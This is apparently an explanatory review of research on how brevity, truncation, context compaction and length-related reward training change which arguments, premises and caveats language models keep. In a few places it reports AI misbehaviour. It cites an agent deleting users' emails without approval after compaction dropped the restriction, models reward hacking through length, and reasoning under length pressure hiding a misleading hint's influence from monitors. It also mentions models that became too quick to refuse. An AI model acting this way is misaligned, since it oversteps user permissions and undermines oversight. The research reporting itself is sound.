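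The participants also chose the best way to report a typical treatment finding. Among the people, 64% preferred "This study suggests that" and only 6% preferred the bare generic. Many disliked "might", and one objected that a claim with "might" "doesn't need any study at all". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, and in one reply it said that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. That explanation is about clarity, not length, though it may not reflect what drives the model's choices. DeepSeek mostly agreed with the people. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training plays a role, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident ones.

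On a contested question, it also matters which side's claims keep their hedges. In the 50-word answer about school uniforms quoted earlier, the claim that uniforms "reduce bullying over clothes" is unhedged, but the claim that they limit self-expression follows "Critics say", so only the case against uniforms reads as someone's opinion. Scoring the answer against a checklist of key points would miss this difference, because both sides get an argument. If short answers tend to hedge the side they recommend against and drop the hedges from the other, they could be more one-sided than their choice of arguments suggests. Neither the studies of science summaries nor Phare tested this, since none of them compared the hedges on two sides of a debate.

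## Do arguments with several steps lose out?

A claim such as "Uniforms reduce bullying" can stand alone in a short answer. A multi-step argument can't, because its conclusion follows only from several premises taken together. Here is the captive-market argument against uniforms, written out with four premises:

1. Schools that require a crested blazer usually let only one shop sell it.
2. A shop without competitors charges more.
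3. Higher prices hit poor families hardest.
4. Schools adopt uniforms to hide the gap between rich and poor pupils.

So a compulsory uniform can widen the gap it should hide.

The argument takes 48 words, nearly all of a 50-word answer. Cutting the middle two premises saves 12 words but leaves only the claims that one shop sells the blazer and that schools want to hide the gap, and neither supports the conclusion that uniforms widen it.

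Even random cuts would hurt arguments with several steps more than simple ones. If each premise had an independent 70% chance of being kept in a shorter answer, an argument with one premise would survive 70% of the time, but one with four would survive intact only 24% of the time (0.7<sup>4</sup>). A model can avoid this by keeping or dropping whole arguments, though keeping long ones takes more words.

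Brevity could also make the model reason worse before it reaches a conclusion. Researchers have studied this possibility much more than the loss of visible steps, and some results suggest that brevity improves reasoning.

### Do models reason worse when they write less?

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that models gave fewer wrong answers when they wrote fewer steps, on a selected set of problems. We would expect the reverse, because a model can use the steps it writes down to work out its answer.

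Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five standard tests. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) did better than models with at least 70 billion. The large models also wrote about 59% more on these problems. Hakim suspected that this elaboration was leading them into mistakes. To test this, Hakim had three small and four large models answer the 115 problems with no length limit, with an instruction to be brief, and with an instruction to give only the answer. "Brief" meant under 50 words for maths and under 10 for reading comprehension.

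The brevity instruction cut the large models' median answer from 197 tokens to 78. Their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points from 84.4%. The table shows the small models' lead on each test in percentage points. A minus sign means the large models were ahead.

| Test | Problems | Small models' lead, no limit | Small models' lead, brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
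| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and maths) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

The large models wrote less than half as much and got far more answers right, which is strong evidence that a short answer need not come from worse reasoning.

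The size of the gain is less certain, because Hakim picked problems on which large models had done badly. Almost any change to the prompt would turn some of those failures into successes. Hakim did not test the brevity instruction on the other 1,370 problems, where a loss of only 2.2 points would cancel the gain. The two reversals rest on 13 and 11 problems. Hakim calls the overall narrowing of the gap an upper estimate, since the chosen large models were especially prone to elaborate.

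BoolQ, where brevity did not help, may be the closest of the five tests to a multi-step argument. Hakim argues that the extra text helps because the questions require readers to combine several sentences of a passage. The ten-word limit could also explain the result.

Asking for the answer alone lowered accuracy in both groups of models. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They switched off each model's separate reasoning mode, or set it to the minimum if it couldn't be switched off, and then tried stricter controls. One was an instruction to answer "without any reasoning". Another started the reply with "The answer is", so that the model had to commit to an answer before doing any working. The table shows how often answers contained visible reasoning, averaged over all six models, and the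 accuracy of four of the models.

| Type of question | Visible reasoning, mode off | Visible reasoning, told to give only the answer | Accuracy, mode off | Accuracy, answer forced first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% | 84% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 78% | 60% |
| Open-ended maths | 99.7% | 62% | 84% | 33% |

On open-ended problems, models mostly kept reasoning when told not to. The instruction still lowered accuracy by about 15 points on those problems, but by very little on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Forcing models to give the answer first lowered accuracy much more.

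Both studies suggest that a few dozen words of reasoning are enough for many problems, but that models struggle when they have to answer before writing any. Short answers to contested questions often open with a verdict, as the 50-word answer about school uniforms does. Unless the model has reasoned beforehand, the rest of the answer can only defend that verdict.

Some evidence suggests that answers of intermediate length are the most accurate. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models 300 questions about pictures and sorted each model's answers into fifths by length. When models received everything in one turn, average accuracy from the shortest fifth to the longest was 55.8%, 57.7%, 58.9%, 54.4% and 40.8%. When the material arrived in pieces over several turns, accuracy fell steadily with length. They conclude that some of the length in single-turn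 answers is useful reasoning, and warn against penalising length everywhere. However, the models chose their own lengths and may have written more on harder questions. A typical single-turn answer was only about 18 characters long, so the best length for an essay could be very different.

The benefit of written reasoning also depends on the model. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared models that reason at length with models trained to be concise, again on questions about images. Long reasoning was better in four of eight task groups for models with 2 billion parameters, but in only one for models with 4 billion.

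Capable models can also handle several premises at once. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that scored above 90% overall did no worse on inference patterns with more than three premises. If such models leave multi-step arguments out of short answers, it is probably not because they can't follow them.

### Short answers after long reasoning

The models in Hakim's brevity experiment reasoned in the answer itself, so limiting the answer's length also limited their reasoning. A model with hidden reasoning may generate thousands of tokens of argument before giving a 50-word answer about uniforms, so the answer's length is a poor measure of how carefully the model weighed the question.

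The reader may get none of that argument. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. DeepSeek-R1 often replied extremely briefly, although the prompt asked for an explanation. The researchers looked at some of its reasoning and found that it had considered both the problem and its opponent's points, but left all of this out of its reply. They suspect that this made the debates less useful, because the other model had no argument to respond to.

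Hidden reasoning costs money and time, so developers also train models to keep it short. The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the training reward for every token. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tried this on a model with 1 billion parameters, using the rule

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.005 × number of tokens

On GSM8K, the average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward, which the training was meant to increase, still rose from about 0.15 (0.539 − 0.392) to 0.21 (0.356 − 0.147), because the length penalty fell by more than accuracy did.

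A more selective penalty can avoid this. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer, then puts most of the penalty on steps that contribute little. Reasoning became 56.3% shorter on average and accuracy rose by 4.3%. But the method needs a known correct answer, so it can't identify dispensable steps in arguments about questions that have none, such as whether schools should keep uniforms.

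Shorter reasoning can also be a worse guide to what the model does. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models with three kinds of length pressure. They measured how much a model's reasoning on one case helped other models predict its answer on a similar case. It helped significantly less in 11 of 15 settings.

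The loss came mainly from the trained models answering less consistently, rather than from omissions in the shorter reasoning. One model still named blood glucose as the main sign of diabetes, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels. Other settings showed no loss, and in one of them the reasoning became 65% shorter and a better guide to the model's answers.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added misleading hints to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. When Qwen3 8B followed the hint, its reasoning did not mention it in 6% of cases before the training and in 40% under the tightest length target. In one example, the shortened reasoning gave clinical arguments for the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. The influence of a user's views was easier to see, and remained visible even when reasoning was up to 70% shorter.

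### Do the steps reach the reader?

Accuracy tests don't measure whether short answers show fewer steps. They score only the final answer, so a correct "50" gets the same mark with or without its working. The final answer is often all a person with a maths problem needs. But someone deciding about school uniforms needs to see the steps, because nobody can mark "keep them" right or wrong. Brevity could therefore improve a model's accuracy and still leave readers without the reasoning they need to assess its verdict.

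The best evidence that models favour conclusions over reasons comes from summaries of legal opinions. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, had eight models with up to 14 billion parameters summarise long opinions, and checked which issues, reasons and conclusions the summaries included. In a sample of 100 cases, the summaries covered conclusions best, even when the passages compared were of similar length. The models omitted between 36% and 56% of the facts in the important arguments, but got only 2% to 5% wrong.

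A shortage of words doesn't explain these omissions. Elaraby and Litman asked for summaries as long as the human ones, which covered almost all of the same facts. The comparison favours the human summaries, since their contents helped define which arguments were important, but it shows that the material could fit. Elaraby and Litman did not vary the length, so a tighter limit might still strengthen the preference for conclusions.

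Training can also make a model use fewer of the words that join the steps of an argument. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a small model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model judged pairs of its own arguments, and the training rewarded the winners but penalized length. By its second pass through the dilemmas, the model used "because", "though" and "even if" less, and "must" and "should" more.

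"Because" links a claim to its reason and "though" introduces a point against it, so a loss of both suggests firmer verdicts with fewer stated reasons. Some steps may have been reworded rather than dropped, since "thus" became more common. Every version of the training included the length deduction, so the experiment can't show whether the deduction caused the change. The model's own judgements also favoured "must" and "should".

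Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, come closer to counting steps. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to break 3,175 arguments into premises, including implicit ones, and then used GPT-5.2 to label each premise as stated or unstated. The table gives the averages for six of their seven sources.

| Source | Words per argument | Premises | Unstated premises |
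|---|---|---|---|
| Debater's handbook, 1950 edition | 43 | 5.6 | 47% |
| Debater's handbook, 2010 edition | 84 | 5.8 | 52% |
| Procon.org, a debate website | 178 | 6.5 | 45% |
| Anthropic's persuasion dataset | 252 | 8.5 | 40% |
| Arguments by GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 333 | 9.1 | 38% |
| *New York Times* debate column | 398 | 8.1 | 42% |

The newspaper arguments are nine times as long as those in the 1950 handbook but have only 1.5 times as many premises. A skilled writer can evidently fit an argument with five or six premises into 43 words by stating about three and relying on the reader to supply the rest.

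The shorter sources leave a larger share of their premises unstated, but part of that difference may come from the method. To make an argument logically valid, the software often adds a premise of the form "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". One extra unstated premise raises the share more in an argument that has few premises. The sources differ in author, date and purpose as well as length. A count of premises also doesn't show whether they form a chain or support the conclusion separately.

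Nobody seems to have asked a model the same contested question at several lengths and counted the steps in its arguments. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan varied the length, but their key points are single claims. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments on dilemmas and opinion questions. It tracked which values the arguments expressed, but not how each argument reached its conclusion.

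Argument maps, which record how claims support or oppose one another, would suit the task. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) built a test from Kialo, a website where users arrange debates as argument maps. Models taking the test count opinions, match them to longer versions and judge which side a text favours. But the test doesn't measure how many steps an argument has, or what happens to those steps when an answer gets shorter.

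A count of steps would also need to allow for what readers already believe. Most people can supply "A shop without competitors charges more", so omitting it may do little harm. They would have more trouble supplying a premise from a religious or political tradition they don't know. So two arguments could have the same number of steps and lose the same number, but only the unfamiliar one would stop making sense.

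## What is lost when the text a model reads is cut or compressed?

Arguments can also disappear when nobody has asked for a short answer. A token limit may cut a reply off, a model may make poor use of part of a long input, or software may replace the early part of a conversation with a summary. Researchers have measured how unevenly models use long inputs containing political viewpoints. The effect of cutting off a reply can mostly be calculated with arithmetic. Most evidence on repeated summarising concerns instructions and facts, so its effect on viewpoints is an inference.

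### When a limit cuts off the answer

Suppose a chatbot is going to write 300 words about school uniforms, 180 in favour and then 120 against, but a token limit stops it after 200. The reader gets the whole case for uniforms and only 20 words of the case against, which may be little more than "Critics, however, raise several objections". The table shows the effect of the same limit when the sides come in a different order.

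| Reply | Words for | Words against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 180 | 120 | 40% |
| Cut at 200, case for comes first | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| Cut at 200, case against comes first | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| Cut at 200, sides mixed evenly throughout | 120 | 80 | 40% |

Any slant comes from the order in which the sides appear. If each side came first equally often, the case against would average 35% of the visible text, close to its original share. But on social questions, the models in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's experiment mostly opened with the libertarian side. If the rest of that side's case tends to come right after the opening, cuts will favour it more often than not.

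A reply that stops in mid-sentence at least warns the reader that something is missing, which a finished 50-word answer does not.

### Does the order of a long input matter?

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions less accurately when the relevant document was in the middle of a long input than when it was at the start or end. They called this "lost in the middle". For GPT-3.5, the drop could exceed 20 percentage points.

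The largest current models can find a single fact almost equally well wherever it appears in the text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents per question and placed the one with the answer at five different positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, and DeepSeek V4's by 2.7. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, varied by 6.8 points. The DeepSeek models' accuracy varied less across positions when they reasoned before answering.

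However, the other 19 documents were random, so the right one was fairly easy to recognise. A dissenting article in a debate covers the same topic as the articles around it, and a model asked for a summary isn't told to look for it.

An article's position in the input still matters when a model summarises opposing views. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 40 sets of news articles on abortion, each with one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly in 150 to 220 words. The summary was closer in meaning to an article when that article came first than when it came second or third, whatever its stance.

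The effect was small to medium, and two other measures, shared wording and factual support, showed no reliable difference. Ma also didn't check which arguments the summaries contained. Still, the articles had at most 1,600 words, so the order of an input can matter even when it isn't very long.

The effect was much larger in some summaries of parliamentary debates. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. Another model read each summary and reconstructed what each speaker had said. The closer the reconstruction was to the original speech, the higher the speaker's score, up to 1. The table gives expected scores, calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

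| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker | Middle speaker, two-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The Claude models favoured early speakers, while the two small models favoured late ones and ignored many in the middle. GPT-5 treated speakers the most evenly. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the bias.

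In the two-level method, the model first summarised each speech separately under headings such as position, argument and proposal. It then combined the material under each heading across speeches and wrote the final summary from that. This improved the middle speakers' scores for every model, although the first speakers' scores fell in the GPT-5 and Claude summaries. Left-of-centre parties fared better even after the researchers allowed for speaking order, so order was not the only source of unevenness.

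These results seem to conflict with *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which found that a comment's position in a list of up to 1,000 had no consistent effect. One possible reason is that a comment on tariffs usually has near-duplicates elsewhere in the list, so a summary can include its view even if the model overlooked that comment. Speeches have fewer near-duplicates, and the parliamentary test also required the summary to link each view to the right speaker.

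### Bad position or too little support?

A summary can leave out a dissenting document because of where the document appears in the input or because other documents outnumber it. Moving the document and changing the number on each side can show which is the cause. Suppose nine articles support uniforms and one opposes them. If the objection appears in 30% of summaries when its article is fifth and 70% when it is first, the article's position is the cause. If it appears in 30% of summaries wherever the article is, but in 80% once there are five articles on each side, the objection was being left out because it was outnumbered.

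Ma's experiment isolates the effect of position because each stance had one article. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) always used four observations supporting one convention and one supporting another, but moved the lone observation from oldest to newest. A model with 32 billion parameters usually stayed with the majority even when the lone observation came last. A 14-billion-parameter model often gave the last observation too much weight, so coming last can also help a minority view. The task was much simpler than weighing arguments.

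A minority view may also have less text supporting it. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with 1,838 texts that each contained three or four answers to a question. Some answers had long supporting passages, while each minority answer had a single sentence. One text on returning online purchases discussed the rules in the European Union, China and Japan at length and mentioned Australia's only once.

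The researchers told models to cover the distinct perspectives and showed them examples. For texts with four perspectives, the limit was five, nine or 17 sentences. The table shows how often models included every perspective.

| Model | Half the default length | Default length | Double the default length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 55% | 68% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 40% | 58% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 54% | 63% |
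| GPT-5.4 mini | 35% | 43% | 52% |

Shorter summaries lost more, even though five sentences leave room for four perspectives. But a text counts as a failure if it omits even one perspective, which makes the losses look worse than they are. If all four perspectives were equally and independently likely to survive, Gemma 4 31B's 68% success rate would mean that each survived about 91% of the time, and its 55% rate would mean about 86%.

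Man and colleagues don't report separately how often minority and dominant perspectives were kept, so their results can't show whether minority perspectives were lost more often or both were lost at similar rates. The perspectives were also scientific explanations and national rules, not people's opinions.

### How compaction works

Long conversations can fill a model's context window, as can the work of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools. Compaction frees up space:

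1. Software tracks the length of the conversation until it reaches a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. A model writes a summary of the conversation so far.
3. The summary replaces the older messages, and the model continues from it.
4. When the window fills up again, the model summarises the earlier summary together with everything since, as *RECAP* (2026) describes.

A second reason for compaction, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, is that response quality declines as a conversation grows. Users can't always check what compaction removed. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, its interface returns the compacted material in an encrypted form that people aren't meant to interpret. Developers can also delete old material without summarising it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a rule that clears old tool results, which could include the only article that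 disagreed with the rest.

Compaction instructions usually focus on continuing the work. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 of them and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. It also warns that an agent can't tell a plan it wrote into the summary from an established fact. If a model helping a school board writes "next: draft the case for keeping uniforms" in its summary, it may later treat the decision as settled and have no record of the objections.

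### What survives

Researchers have mostly studied whether users' instructions survive when text is cut or compressed. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction. After its context was compacted into a summary, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the restriction.

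Wang and colleagues also inserted constraints of this kind into long conversations and agent records. On average, only 17% survived one compaction. Truncating the text to the five most recent turns preserved essentially none of the constraints placed at the start. When a model wrote the summary, retention depended on the amount of compression. In one set of conversations, retention reached about 90% for inputs of 10,000 tokens, then fell as the inputs grew to 100,000 tokens while the summaries stayed about the same length.

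*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher survival rate of 81% for 269 constraints in 44 real coding sessions. The two studies used different models and kinds of conversation, so neither figure is a general rate.

In the coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what not to do. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps the information needed to continue the task, which rarely includes prohibitions. A model may just as easily drop objections to decisions the user has already made, but they did not test objections.

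Man and colleagues tested more directly whether summaries keep caveats, though only over one round of summarizing. Some of their texts contained a claim that held only under a stated condition, such as a wildlife estimate based on one survey. When explicitly told to keep the condition, Gemma 4 31B did so 85% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 84% and GPT-5.4 mini 50%.

### Losing a little each time

Repeated summarising can turn a modest loss into a large one. Suppose each pass has an 80% chance of keeping a caveat and a 95% chance of keeping the claim it qualifies. If nothing lost is restored, the caveat has about a 33% chance (0.8<sup>5</sup>) of surviving five passes, compared with about 77% (0.95<sup>5</sup>) for the claim.

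| Passes | Claim survives | Caveat survives | Caveat's chance relative to the claim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 60% | 11% | 18% |

The skew grows with every pass, although the way the model treats the two sentences does not change from one pass to the next. A difference that is hard to detect in one summary could therefore matter a great deal in a long conversation.

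Real losses also accumulate, but not at a constant rate. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no work derived from the original. The summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. If each summary had dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first, the tenth would have omitted about 2.9.

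Differences between models may explain part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries left out an average of 0.51 rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex's left out 2.73, so some models lose most rules immediately and others keep most of them for longer. The average for later summaries may also give more weight to the models that compact most often.

These losses can be hard to notice. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores barely changed with how often compaction happened, because the agents could reread their own files. But the rules existed only in the conversation, as would an objection that a user typed in passing.

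Truncation and repeated summarising can also combine to remove information. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) followed the notes a model kept about a user over 50 sessions. In session 8, a line about the user's favourite skincare brand was at word 136 of 340. By session 30, newer notes had pushed it to word 1,164 of 1,255. The next five rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the software cut them from the end, and the line was lost even though it was no less true or relevant than before.

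*ConCise* (2026) argues mathematically that such losses build up when a model rewrites its whole summary each time, but not when it only adds new conclusions to a list. However, the growing list limits how long this can go on. Wang and colleagues did something similar with instructions by having a small model extract constraints from the user's messages and store them separately from the summary, which preserved 90% to 95% of them. The same could be done with objections and minority findings, but nobody seems to have tried it or tracked a dissenting view through repeated compaction.

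## Does training reward long answers or short ones?

Early preference training pushed models strongly towards longer answers. Developers have since tried to remove that bias, and some newer reward models give wordy answers lower scores on certain tasks. Pressure in either direction affects a model's default length and may also affect which arguments the model includes.

### How a slight preference grows

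The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Some developers use a language model for this instead.
2. A reward model learns to score answers so that the preferred answer in each pair tends to score higher.
3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

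Step 2 usually assumes that people's choices depend on the difference between two scores, R(A) and R(B):

P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>R(A)</sup> / (e<sup>R(A)</sup> + e<sup>R(B)</sup>)

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that always picking the longer answer matches 57.1% of people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers at a similar rate, say 57% of the time, the reward model can match this by scoring the longer answer 0.28 points higher, since ln(0.57/0.43) = 0.28.

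In step 3, the language model would score best if it multiplied each answer's original probability by e<sup>R/β</sup>, up to a constant, where β is the strength of the penalty on drifting. If β is 0.04 and two answers were equally likely before training, a lead of 0.28 points would make one about 1,150 times as likely as the other. Real training stops well short of that, but it can still turn a slight preference in the data into a strong tendency.

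Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this growth in a 7-billion-parameter model, using a penalty of 0.04. They trained it on three sets of comparisons. The longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one in each set, but the reward models' scores still correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72.

| Comparisons | Average tokens before training | Average tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
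|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions, human choices) | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations, automatic choices) | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The last column is based on comparing the scores of answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, almost all the improvement in score came from longer answers.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to answers near a target length. On WebGPT, LLM judges preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained the ordinary way. Results were similarly close on the other two datasets.

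The judges' own liking for length may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. The length-trained model averaged 118 tokens on WebGPT. The longest of eight answers from the untrained model averaged 141 tokens, but the judges preferred those answers only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on drifting discouraged padding and repetition, so the model learned to be more descriptive. A reward for length may therefore add some content as well as words.

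### Judges and direct preference optimisation

The bias remained when a language model replaced human raters. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative-writing requests. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large.

Longer answers can be better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with people's on a set of conversations. GPT-4 mostly agreed with people when they chose the longer answer and mostly disagreed when they chose the shorter one. On a measure based on that difference, where zero means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. People also tended to favour longer answers, but less strongly.

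Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the language model so that preferred answers become more probable, relative to the original model, than rejected ones. The language model then has an implicit reward for each answer:

implicit reward = β × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

The implicit reward for a whole answer is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer has more terms that can add to the total. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Park and colleagues in which the implicit reward had little to do with length on data like the training pairs, but was substantially related to length in answers the trained model wrote. Those answers were also longer than the ones in the training data. Adding a length penalty made them shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward in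 11 of 12 settings.

The bias towards long answers persists. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their rewards, reports that they most commonly do so through writing style, especially length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five LLM judges and found that most favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When one answer was a truncated version of the other, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. So a judge that penalises filler can still detect missing content, at least when the end of an answer is cut off.

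### Have newer reward models turned against length?

The clearest evidence of a change comes from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B write a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems from the GSM8K test. The solutions were similar in length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution "in a much more verbose way", lengthening it to 477 words.

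Five reward models scored the solutions. The table shows how often each gave the correct solution a higher score than the incorrect one. The last two columns show the results after a correction for length, described below.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
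| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were equally long, so its 83.7% comes from favouring the longer text. The four newer models were fairly good at spotting the correct solution, but less so when it was wordy. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for length.

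The reversal holds for padded maths solutions but not for answers in general. The researchers also had the reward models score 64 answers to each of 512 general requests. Three of the four newer models still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with average correlations of 0.07 to 0.13, compared with 0.17 for DeBERTa. Only the AllenAI model gave longer answers slightly lower scores, with an average correlation of −0.06.

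The two results are compatible because the verbose maths solutions added explanation to an answer that was already complete, whereas a longer answer to an open question may contain something new. It is reasonable to mark down padding, but not so much that a correct solution loses to a wrong one. On contested questions, the newer models' bias is probably closer to the small preference for length than to the penalty seen in maths. All five are open models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so commercial chatbots may have been trained with quite different rewards.

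### Subtracting length from the score

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, before converting that list into a score. The correction changes the list:

1. Average the lists for many verbose correct solutions and, separately, for the concise versions.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length one. This gives p, the direction in which verbose and concise solutions differ.
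3. For each new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p: h′ = h − (p · h)p.
4. Calculate the score from h′.

If h had only two numbers, say 3 for verbosity and 4 for everything else, the correction would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4).

The method narrowed the gap between concise and verbose solutions in every model. Without length as a guide, DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 46% on both versions, which showed that it had learned little about maths. On a broader test of reward models, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

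The correction removes whatever differs between the two sets of examples. In maths, that difference is mostly wordiness. If someone built the examples from long and short answers about school uniforms, the long ones would also contain more arguments, and the correction could remove the reward for the extra arguments too.

### What else changes when length is corrected?

A more common approach is to subtract a penalty for length during training. Lamparth and colleagues used one on Llama 3.2 3B, with one of the newer reward models from the table:

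reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They trained the model four times at each of three penalty strengths. With λ at 8, a 200-token answer loses 16 points.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
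| Average confidence stated by the model | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers by a sixth. The model also got open questions wrong more often while stating higher confidence, and its stated confidence predicted correctness less well. The decline didn't appear in multiple-choice accuracy. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

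Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When training can no longer raise the score through length, it does so through another feature that the reward model scores highly. They argue that this feature was confidence, because hedges take up words and reward models tend to give them lower scores.

That explanation fits the direction of the change but could account for only part of its size. Stated confidence rose by 4 points and accuracy fell by 15, so most of the gap's growth comes from additional wrong answers. The researchers did not count hedges. The accuracy figure at the strongest penalty is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. The experiment used only one language model, one reward model and one dataset.

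The side effect may differ in other training setups. The paper cites Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty with a different reward model and found that the trained models became too quick to refuse requests. Lamparth and colleagues, however, found no clear change in how often their own model abandoned an answer when a user challenged it.

A length correction can also weaken the link between score and length across all requests without weakening it among answers to the same request, which are what training compares. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that estimates how scores rise with length across all requests and subtracts the trend. The average correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all requests. Among answers to the same request, it grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and often reversed direction. For Skywork Qwen 0.6B, it went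 from +0.09 to −0.23. The linear correction by Fein and colleagues did better, though the two papers share several authors.

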